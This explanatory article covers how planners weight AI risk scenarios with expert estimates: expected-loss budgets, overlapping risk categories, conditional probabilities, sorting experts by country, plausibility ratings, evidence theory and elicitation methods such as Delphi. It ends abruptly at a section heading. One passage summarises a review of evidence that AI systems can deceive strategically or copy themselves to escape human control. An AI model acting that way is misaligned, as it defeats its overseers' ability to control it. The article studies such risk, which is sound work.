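# Expert weights for AI risk scenarios, and how they differ between countries

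## What a scenario weight is and who supplies it

Governments and companies that prepare for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) usually work with several scenarios. A scenario is a described course of events that planners use to test their plans, such as operators losing control of an AI system. Planners cannot prepare equally for every scenario, so they give each one a weight, which is its share of the attention or of the expected loss in the plan. They often derive the weights from experts' estimates of how likely and how harmful each scenario is. Experts in different countries and institutions may give different estimates, so the weights can depend on whom the planners ask.

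### A planner with three scenarios

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a planner has $90 million to spend over five years. In her "grid attack" scenario, criminals use AI to black out a large region. In "pathogen", a small group builds a dangerous virus with an AI system's help. In "loss of control", an AI system that runs financial infrastructure stops obeying its operators.

| Scenario | Chance in five years | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Weight | Budget |
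|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack | 10% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | 11% | $10 million |
| Pathogen | 1% | $200 billion | $2 billion | 44% | $40 million |
| Loss of control | 2% | $100 billion | $2 billion | 44% | $40 million |

Expected loss is chance times loss, and the weight is each scenario's share of the $4.5 billion total. The grid attack is by far the likeliest of the three and gets the least money. The rule itself is conventional. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, under which organisations rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and spend in proportion to expected harm. (A planner who knew how much loss each extra million would avert could do better than a proportional split.)

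*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, advises planners to stop debating precise probabilities and to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked it. Defence planners already work this way. The advice helps a planner choose which scenarios to consider, but she still needs weights to divide the $90 million among them. If she splits the money evenly, she has given each scenario a weight of one third, even if she never writes down a probability. The split matters because, as Sarma and colleagues also point out, money spent on a speculative scenario can't be spent on present problems.

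She can't get the 10%, 1% and 2% by counting past cases, as she could for floods or car crashes, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 26% a year, ten years would still pass without one about one time in twenty (0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, ten clean years would therefore rule out only chances above 26% a year, which doesn't help someone choosing between 1% and 2%. The calculation also assumes that the chance is the same every year, but AI systems change a great deal in ten years.

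Some risks have more precedents than others. Saeri and colleagues note that cybercrime has enough history to partly anchor an estimate, while misalignment (AI systems acting against the goals of their designers or users) has no historical base rate. Their experts disagreed more about risks of that kind.

### What experts supply

Where data are scarce, planners use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting quantified judgements from specialists. Saeri and colleagues, who work mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. They questioned the panel in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk.

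Each expert gave a threat judgement, which is an estimate of both the likelihood and the severity of a harm. For every risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

A planner needs that whole spread. Saeri and colleagues also report mean severity on the scale from 1 to 5, and three risks tie at 3.49: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) and weapons and cyberattacks. But the mean chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. Even if every catastrophe cost only $100 billion, the expected loss from catastrophes would be $4.9 billion higher for dangerous capabilities. The levels of the scale are not evenly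 spaced in harm (level 3 covers up to 99 casualties, level 5 starts above a million deaths), so averaging them hides the chance of catastrophe, which matters most for the budget.

Survey designers also choose who counts as an expert. Saeri and colleagues required two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk, so they admitted policy advisers and risk managers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, some of whom may never have worked on risk. Neither group has a proven record of forecasting such events. Saeri and colleagues also concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers.

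### When weights behave as probabilities

Suppose the planner sets the losses aside and weights the scenarios by likelihood alone. She would like the weights to behave as probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to 1 across the scenarios. For this to work, no course of events can fall under two scenarios, and together the scenarios must cover all cases. Some studies instead have experts rate plausibility, which is roughly whether a scenario could happen given what is known, not how likely it is.

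Her three chances add up to 13%, so she needs another entry, "none of these", at 87%. She must also assume that no two of the disasters happen within the same five years, or add entries for the combinations.

Real lists of AI risks break the first condition badly. In the list that Saeri and colleagues used, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, such as deceive people or design weapons, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or accident. A terrorist group using an AI system to help it make a bioweapon would belong in both categories, as Saeri and colleagues say.

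The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Writing *W* and *D* for the two, the chance of at least one is

P(*W* or *D*) = P(*W*) + P(*D*) − P(*W* and *D*).

The probability of at least one of the two kinds of catastrophe is 42.5% if no catastrophe falls under both headings, and 21.5% if every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe. These figures are only illustrative, because different subsets of the panel rated the two risks. The data don't show where in that range the probability lies, because the researchers did not ask for joint probabilities. They warn against combining the risk estimates and add that catastrophes are probably correlated.

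The same thing happens across the whole list. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%, for a total of over 210%. Dividing every figure by the total would make them sum to 100%, but the bioweapon would still count twice, and a planner using the result would budget for it twice. Planners can add the expected losses from two separate disasters, but not from one disaster listed under two names.

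One fix is to split the overlapping pair into four cases: only *W*, only *D*, both, or neither. This works for two scenarios, but 24 scenarios would require 2^24, or almost 17 million, cases, which is too many for any panel to assess. The practical alternative is to define the scenarios by a single feature from the start, for instance "a catastrophe that somebody intended", "a catastrophe that nobody intended" and "no catastrophe", with a rule for five-year periods that contain both kinds of catastrophe.

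Gaps between severity levels are easier to miss than overlaps. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore fits neither level, and an expert who thinks it likely has to assign those points to a level that doesn't fit.

### Weights that depend on something else

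An unconditional weight is based on the overall chance that a scenario happens, while a conditional weight is based on the chance that it happens if something else does, such as the adoption of a policy or the arrival of more advanced AI. Experts can give very different numbers for the two without changing their minds.

All the percentages from the panel so far were conditional. They assumed business as usual, in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. Saeri and colleagues also had the experts assume "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible and cost-effective efforts, and the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. A planner who thinks the two futures equally likely can combine them:

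0.5 × 21.5% + 0.5 × 12% ≈ 17%.

This figure is still conditional, because the two futures don't cover all cases. Governments could also do far more than the pragmatic minimum or repeal the rules they have. The conditions are also rather loosely defined. The researchers deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different sets of policies.

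The planner needs different numbers for different decisions. She needs the conditional pair to judge whether safeguards are worth buying, because the drop of nearly ten points between them is the experts' estimate of what the safeguards achieve. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. The planner needs the unconditional figure to size an emergency reserve that must serve under any policy.

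Conditions on the arrival of advanced AI cause more confusion, because people can leave them unstated. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 10% if companies build advanced AI by 2035, and zero if they don't. One expert thinks there is an 80% chance that companies will build it by then, and the other thinks 20%. Asked for an unconditional chance of catastrophe, they answer 8% and 2%. This fourfold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive, though it looks like a disagreement about how dangerous it would be.

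This matters for comparing countries. In the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in autumn 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. An unconditional question about risk would mix that difference in timing with any difference in how dangerous people think the technology is. (The timing question had a condition too. Respondents were to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their 2047 date for a 50% chance is not one for a planner who fears a major war.)

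### Which country an expert belongs to

Researchers can sort experts into national groups by citizenship, residence, workplace or place of training. These criteria agree for someone who has never moved, but AI researchers often move between countries, so the choice of criterion can change which group an expert belongs to.

Lin, an invented expert, has a Chinese passport and a degree from a university in Beijing, and she lives in California and works for a company there. She is Chinese by citizenship and training but American by residence and workplace. If she moved to Vancouver and kept her job, she would be Canadian by residence and still American by workplace.

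One person who trained in one country and works in another can reverse the gap between national averages on a small panel. Suppose Lin, who trained in China and works in the United States, sits on a panel with four colleagues, two who have spent their whole lives in China and two who have spent theirs in the United States. Asked about the loss-of-control scenario, one person in each pair answers 4% and the other 6%, while Lin answers 20%. If we group the panel by where they trained, the Chinese group averages 10% and the American group 5%, but if we group them by where they work, the two averages swap. A real panel would be larger, but it would also include more people like Lin.

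How to assign experts to countries should depend on the question. Place of training makes sense for someone who suspects that teachers and early colleagues shape beliefs about AI. Workplace fits better if they suspect employers' interests, and residence if they suspect local news and politics. Citizenship might matter most where experts advise their own governments. In practice, researchers often use whatever information they can get. Grace and colleagues sorted by the region of the first degree, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), another survey of machine-learning researchers, gives results by undergraduate country and region. Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Mobile*, used both residence and undergraduate country for 524 researchers whom they surveyed in 2019. They note that analysts sometimes use the country of the degree as a stand-in for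 citizenship when they lack citizenship data, which would give the right citizenship for Lin but the wrong one for a Brazilian who studied beside her.

Some studies use looser rules. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports scepticism from participants "with exposure to Chinese AI research communities", which could describe a citizen, a former student or a frequent visitor. The study describes its international comparison as speculative because its data are limited. Saeri and colleagues list their experts by region without stating how they assigned the regions. Of the 211 people listed, 91 are under North America, 76 under Europe, 17 under Asia and two under Africa. Seventeen people are too few to represent Asia under any of the four rules, let alone China or India.

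Institutional background raises the same problem. It means both the kind of body an expert works for (university, company, government, civil society) and the expert's profession, and these can put the same expert in different groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) divides its 111 respondents into AI safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, but a professor of AI safety fits two of these groups. So does Lin, who works for a company, if she does safety research there.

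### From question to budget

Each of these choices affects how the planner divides the money. She chooses a question, such as the unconditional chance of losing control within five years, and Lin and her four colleagues answer it. Sorting them by country produces a difference between groups, whose direction depends on the sorting rule. The planner then pools the answers, which means combining them into one number by a stated rule. A plain average gives 8%. Replacing 2% with 8% in her table raises the weight of the loss-of-control scenario from 44% to 76% and its budget from $40 million to about $69 million, while the budget for the pathogen scenario drops from $40 million to $17 million. Without Lin on the panel, the average would have been 5%.

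## Probability and plausibility are different questions

"Plausible" has at least three meanings in work on risk, and none of them is a probability. Scenario planners usually mean a coherent story about something that could happen. Survey designers mean a point on a rating scale. In evidence theory, a branch of mathematics, plausibility is a quantity with an exact formula. A planner who finds it awkward to ask for the chance of something that has never happened might ask how plausible it is instead, and experts may find that easier to answer, but their answers don't belong in the "chance" column of the planner's table.

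### Stories, ratings and grades of evidence

The oil company Shell, a pioneer of scenario planning, kept probabilities out of its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s. Assigning probabilities requires a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody can write for a distant future full of things no one has imagined. Judging plausibility doesn't require such a list. Two contradictory scenarios can both be plausible, and adding a third doesn't make either less so. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds support for Shell's practice in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who judged outcomes by how much they would surprise us.

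Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call plausibility a central quality criterion for scenarios and ask how it differs from probability, consistency and desirability. *Understanding "plausibility"*, a paper on scenarios for emerging technologies, reports no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, tentatively suggest that some distinctions the field has accepted for decades are unproductive.

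The same confusion appears in recent AI studies. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) studied harms from generative AI in the news media. They had members of the public rate the plausibility of short stories set in the United States in 2029, from 1 ("Not plausible") to 5 ("Extremely plausible"). They then had a language model imitate those ratings, because they needed far more than people could supply. Their instructions to the model defined plausibility as "likelihood by the described time horizon", which is a probability. But the instructions also told the model to check whether the story was coherent, and reserved a score of 3 for coherent stories that need several optimistic assumptions. Each score therefore combined a story's coherence with its likelihood.

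The instructions also set plausibility to 3 when it was "truly indeterminate". A story about which nobody knows anything thus gets the same score as one that experts have studied and found moderately plausible. The difference could matter, because Barnett and colleagues discarded a set of policies if a story's plausibility fell below 3, so an indeterminate story would just pass. (In practice they discarded fewer than one in a thousand.)

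Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use "plausibility" differently, to mean the strength and direction of the evidence, which they explicitly say is not a probability. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. If a study failed on any of these, they graded its evidence "speculative". Otherwise, they graded it "plausible" or "implausible", depending on the direction of the result, and added "weakly" if the scores were mostly middling or "highly" if they were mostly good.

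The evidence for loss of control is summarised as "weakly plausible", which means that it points towards the risk but isn't very good. A planner could easily misread the phrase as "unlikely". The evidence also may not get much better. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world, and for the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to responsibly run the test that would earn a good score. If the planner turned these grades into weights, she would give less money to a scenario because it was too dangerous to test.

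The grades also depend heavily on the grader. Uuk and colleagues worked out what a stricter and a more generous rater might have concluded from the same studies. Agency, a system's ability to plan and act by itself, ranges from "speculative" to "highly plausible". Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, ranges from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". All eight properties get different grades from the two raters. These raters are hypothetical, and the analysis varies only how strictly they score, not how the scores are combined, so the true range may be wider.

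The review gave autonomous replication an overall grade of "speculative" because it found one study that pointed towards the ability and one that pointed against it. A property with only badly flawed studies would have received the same grade. A planner would want to distinguish these cases, because conflicting evidence and missing evidence call for different responses. Evidence theory can represent them separately.

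### A die with three hidden faces

Evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, separates what we know from what we don't. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using it to assess AI risk. ("P(doom)" is the popular name for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Lohn introduces the theory with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. What can we say about rolling a star?

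- One face in six certainly has a star, so our *belief* in a star is 1/6. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome.
- Two faces certainly have no star, which leaves four that could. The *plausibility* of a star is therefore 4/6, or whatever remains after we take away the evidence against it.
- A star appears on one of the three faces we have seen. If that proportion holds for the hidden faces, the *probability* of a star is 1/3.

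With ordinary probabilities, a 1/6 chance of a star implies a 5/6 chance of no star. This isn't true of belief, because the evidence against a star covers only two of the six faces, and three more represent ignorance. Lohn writes this as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that the event will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, and plausibility is *C* + *I*, or 1 − *N*.

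Rolling a die with hidden faces involves both randomness in how it lands and ignorance of what is on those faces. Lohn argues that in AI risk ignorance matters far more than randomness, and that a single number can't show how much of each is behind an expert's answer. An expert who says 25% may have studied the problem thoroughly and concluded that the odds are one in four, or she may know almost nothing and have a little more evidence against a catastrophe than for one.

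### Getting from a triplet to a probability

To connect the triplets with ordinary survey answers, Lohn uses the formula

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*),

which leaves ignorance out. For the die it gives (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3, as above. It amounts to assuming that the unknown part resembles the known part.

That is not the only reasonable assumption. We could suppose that each hidden face is as likely to have a star as not, and so split the ignorance evenly:

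*p* = *C* + *I*/2 = 1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12.

This comes to about 42%, not 33%. In a footnote, Lohn describes ignorance as "effectively a uniform prior (i.e., 0.5)". This fits his formula if we start from even odds on a star and multiply them by the ratio of *C* to *N*. It sounds like the even split, but it can't be if his formula is right. We can't tell from the die itself which approach to use.

The formula fails when an expert has no evidence on one side. An expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about the rest has the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85]. The formula puts her probability of catastrophe at 0.15 / 0.15, or 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives 57.5%. A person with mild evidence of danger and a lot of ignorance seems unlikely to accept the first number, and she might well object to the second.

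This matters for the brief's most striking example. In a study of forecasters, a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, a 250-fold difference. Lohn shows that both groups could nevertheless have the same belief:

| Group | *C* | *N* | *I* | *C*/(*C*+*N*) | *C* + *I*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
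| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In this example, the groups agree about the case for catastrophe, but the sceptics have a good deal of evidence against it and the concerned group has almost none. The size of the gap between their probabilities depends heavily on how the triplets are converted. The last column, which is not in the brief, splits the ignorance evenly, and the same two triplets then give 25% and 50%, a twofold difference instead of a 250-fold one. The concerned group's 0.25 is also very fragile, since moving just 0.001 from ignorance to *C* would raise it to 0.5.

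The triplets are invented because nobody asked the two groups for theirs, and they show only that equal belief is possible. Lohn thinks the groups' beliefs probably did differ. The concerned forecasters cited the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics held that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

We can see what is at stake by returning to the planner's $90 million. Suppose an expert's triplet for the loss-of-control scenario is [0.005, 0.245, 0.75]. Lohn's formula turns it into 2%, the chance in her original table. If she leaves the other two scenarios alone and tries each of the available numbers as the chance, she gets:

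| Number used as the chance | Value | Weight of loss of control | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.5% | 17% | $15 million |
| *C*/(*C*+*N*) | 2% | 44% | $40 million |
| *C* + *I*/2 | 38% | 94% | $84 million |
| Plausibility | 75.5% | 97% | $87 million |

The expert's opinion is the same in every row. The planner would do better to ask him for a probability directly, and to use the triplet to learn how much evidence he thinks supports it. If he is 75% ignorant, for instance, she might pay for research before committing the whole budget to safeguards.

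### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine triplets from several experts. Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. We first have to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are evidence against a catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0], and we multiply the entries in pairs:

- Both experts point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
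- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

The two best-known rules handle the 0.29 of conflict differently. Yager's rule treats it as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, far below either expert's own figure. This is correct if the experts are independent, because each then brings separate evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, and two pieces of evidence are stronger than one. (When there is no ignorance, Bayes' theorem gives the same answer.) But if A and B have read the same articles, as AI experts often have, the rule counts those articles twice. For that case Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives a figure between the two experts' own.

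The remaining 85% and 80% could also represent ignorance, which would make the triplets [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. Neither expert then has evidence against a catastrophe, so their evidence doesn't conflict and both rules give a belief of 0.32. As a compromise, an analyst who considers each expert only 30% reliable can multiply *C* and *N* by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance, which turns A's [0.15, 0.85, 0] into [0.045, 0.255, 0.7].

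| What the rest of the 100% means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

"15%" and "20%" can combine into a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. The choice of combining rule matters much less here than the analyst's guess about what the experts meant, and asking them one more question would have removed most of the guesswork.

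Sharp disagreement causes worse problems. Suppose two experts must say which of the planner's scenarios is causing a catastrophe that has already begun. One is 99% certain of the grid attack, the other is 99% certain of the pathogen, and each gives the remaining 1% to loss of control. Loss of control is the only scenario they both consider possible, and their combined weight on it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the remainder up to 1, which makes loss of control certain even though both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives loss of control a belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which is more sensible but doesn't help anyone choose a response. The example is adapted from one by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose work Lohn cites when he concedes that combination rules can produce paradoxical results.

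Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, raised a more general objection in his 1990 paper *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, arguing that beliefs updated by these methods cannot serve as a basis for rational decisions. Lohn calls him a frequent critic but quotes only a friendly remark from the paper, that belief and plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl also argued there that the methods for pooling evidence make no use of this richness. The planner has already met a version of the problem with decisions. A belief of 0.5% and a plausibility of 75.5% would justify a budget of $15 million or $87 million, and she needs something outside the theory to choose between them.

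Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule is always the right one, and he calls the strange and varied results an important shortcoming. He adds that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility than with probability, because they have had more practice with probability, although people sometimes find it easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true. He knew of no previous application to AI risk. He says his main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, rather than to improve accuracy. His modest recommendation still holds despite the problems with the formula and the rules. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add two questions, one about the strength of the evidence for the event and one about the strength of the evidence against it.

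### Dividing ratings by their sum

Most planners will have ratings, not triplets. They can turn ratings into weights by dividing each rating by the total, but the weights will resemble probabilities only in adding up to 1. For example, if experts rate the grid attack 4 out of 5, the pathogen 4 and loss of control 2, the total is 10 and the weights are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, but they affect the weights. If the survey had run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same opinions would have appeared as 3, 3 and 1, and the weights would have been 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The share for loss of control would have fallen by more than a quarter. A scale that starts at 1 also can't give any scenario a weight of zero. If two scenarios are rated 5, a third that every expert considers impossible still gets 1/11 of the total, or 9%. And no scenario can get more than five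 times the weight of another, while the chances in the planner's original table differed by a factor of ten.

Describing a scenario twice can also inflate its share. Suppose the planner splits the grid attack into one version in which the criminals want a ransom and another in which they want to cause chaos. Each version is about as plausible as the original, so the experts rate both 4. The ratings are now 4, 4, 4 and 2, and the grid attack's share rises from 0.40 to 8/14, or 0.57. A probability would instead be divided between the two versions. If the chance of a grid attack is 10%, the ransom version might get 7% and the chaos version 3%.

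In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) provide a real example from another topic, whether AI systems are conscious. Their model gives a separate answer for each of 13 theories and perspectives on consciousness. To combine the answers, they asked 13 experts to rate the plausibility of each perspective from 0 to 10, averaged the ratings for each perspective, and divided each average by the total of the averages.

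The average ratings ran from 1.69 to 5.92, so the weights run from about 3% to 11%. Individual experts disagreed widely, with ratings from 0 to 9 for the view that consciousness depends on similarity to biological organisms. Two of the 13 perspectives concern recurrence, in which signals loop back through a system. Their average ratings were only 3.23 and 3.92, but together they get 13% of the weight, more than the highest-rated perspective. Averaging the raw ratings also gives more influence to experts who rate everything higher. One expert gave 80 points in total and another only 33, so the first had more than twice as much influence on the weights.

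Using these weights instead of equal ones hardly changed the results here. The model's median probability that the language models of 2024 were conscious was 8% either way, and the figure for chickens moved only from 47% to 49%. Shiller and colleagues also warn against taking the probabilities at face value, partly because their list of perspectives isn't complete.

### Why detail makes a scenario convincing

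The details that make a good scenario feel real can distort estimates of its probability. Adding a detail to an event can't make it more likely. The chance that an AI system stops obeying its operators must be at least as high as the chance that it stops obeying them after a rushed update on a holiday weekend, because the first includes the second. People often judge the more detailed description to be more likely, because it includes a cause and is easier to picture. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper.

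Professional forecasters make the mistake too. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, even though the second outcome can't happen without the first.

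Each uncertain detail added to an AI scenario makes the full scenario less likely. If the chance of losing control of the system is 2%, and the story adds three details that each have a 70% chance of being right given everything before them, the chance of the full story is 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.7%. The stories that Barnett and colleagues used averaged 342 words. In one of them, a reporter, a labourer, a mayor and an activist in a small American city all see misleading AI-generated news in 2029. These exact events have almost no chance of happening, but most readers would call the story plausible because they take it as an example of a broader kind of event. Different readers may have different kinds of event in mind.

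The planner can avoid this by writing each scenario twice. The long version is for testing plans, where the details help people notice what they would need. The short version is for asking experts for a probability, and it states a precise event, a date and a threshold for the damage.

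## How experts' judgements are collected

The planner now has a short, precise question about each scenario and must choose how to put it to her panel. She can send everyone a questionnaire once, send it again after showing the experts each other's answers, or have them talk before they answer again. These procedures differ in how well they deal with anchoring, status effects and misunderstanding. Anchoring occurs when a number that people have just seen, even an irrelevant one, pulls their own estimates towards it. Status effects occur when people defer to a senior or self-assured colleague. Misunderstanding occurs when two experts read the same words differently and so answer different questions.

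### A single survey

In a single survey, such as the one Grace and colleagues ran among AI researchers, each expert answers alone and only once. Experts don't see each other's answers, so they can't anchor on them or defer to the people who gave them. The questionnaire can still anchor them, for instance through an example probability in the instructions.

Misunderstandings do the most damage in this format because they go unnoticed. The analyst sees only a number, and an expert who misread the question never hears a colleague's answer that might prompt her to reread it.

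Even when everyone understands the question, the answers may not contain the risk estimates a planner needs. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that over half of respondents put the risk of a potentially catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. That group would include both someone who puts the risk at 0.2% and would accept 0.1%, and someone who puts it at 20% and would accept 10%. The planner can't turn this result into a weight because each answer mixes an estimate of the risk with a tolerance for it.

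### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, repeats the survey with feedback:

1. Experts answer separately and give their reasons.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons.
3. Experts answer again, and may keep or change their first answers.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the answers settle, the facilitator reports an average or a median.

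Without names, experts can't tell whether a professor or a junior analyst wrote an argument, so they have to judge it on its merits. But the summary of the group's answers still anchors them. Lin and her four colleagues answered 4%, 6%, 4%, 6% and 20% to the loss-of-control question, with a median of 6%. If each of them moves halfway towards the median, the answers become 5%, 6%, 5%, 6% and 13%. The average drops from 8% to 7% and the range halves. Lin may have moved because she learned something from her colleagues' reasons, or only because she dislikes standing out. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to read what she wrote when she changed her answer.

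### The MIT and Queensland study

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database and from panellists' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other 109 panel members joined through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

Experts answered only about risks they said they knew, so 34 people answered about environmental harm and 163 about lack of transparency. Each expert covered eight or nine risks on average. For each risk, an expert spread her 100 points twice, once for business as usual and once for pragmatic mitigations. She also rated seven kinds of actor on vulnerability and responsibility, and 14 economic sectors on vulnerability. The average expert therefore spread points about 17 times and gave more than 230 ratings.

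In the later rounds, experts saw histograms of the panel's answers, the written comments, and a language model's summaries of those comments. The researchers also filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time. This made it easy to leave an answer unchanged, so an expert may have kept one because she was sure of it or because she was tired.

These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

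| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Misalignment, the risk closest to the planner's loss-of-control scenario, isn't in the table. Its chance of catastrophe fell by 8 points to 9% with mitigations, so it must have been about 17% without them, higher than two of the risks in the table. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed above 10% with mitigations.

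Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling their experts, so each interval shows how much the average might change with another draw of similar people, but not how far the panel is from the truth or what a different sort of panel would say. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on "catastrophic", and the first four intervals overlap so much that the order of those risks means little.

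The researchers also asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most, whatever their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8% of the panel. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may care about harms that the severity scale leaves out.

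The written comments revealed some misunderstandings. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from biased AI systems or only the harm beyond what would happen without them. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive test that their insurance won't cover, they might be no better off without the formula. Two experts who agreed on every fact would give different numbers if they disagreed about which harm to count. The expert raised the question in response to other people's comments, but the rounds included no discussion in which the panel could settle it.

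"Catastrophic" was ambiguous too. It could mean more than a million deaths, or a worldwide lock-in of authoritarian rule, which Saeri and colleagues concede might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Two experts who both answer 20% may therefore be thinking of outcomes that differ a hundredfold in severity, and multiplying that 20% by a single loss figure will give the wrong expected loss for at least one of them.

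Self-selection may have raised the estimates in two ways. Worried experts may have been more likely to volunteer, and the experts rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones they worry about most. Forecasters in tournaments have given far lower chances of catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, but they used a much stricter definition, which requires at least 800 million deaths.

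Europeans and North Americans make up 79% of the experts whose region Saeri and colleagues list. Neither the paper nor its supplement breaks the results down by region. Readers could do this with the study's public data, but if the 17 Asian experts chose each risk as often as the other experts did, only seven or eight of them rated dangerous capabilities and about five rated weapons and cyberattacks. In a group of five, one person who answers 70% instead of 20% raises the average by ten percentage points.

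### The IDEA protocol

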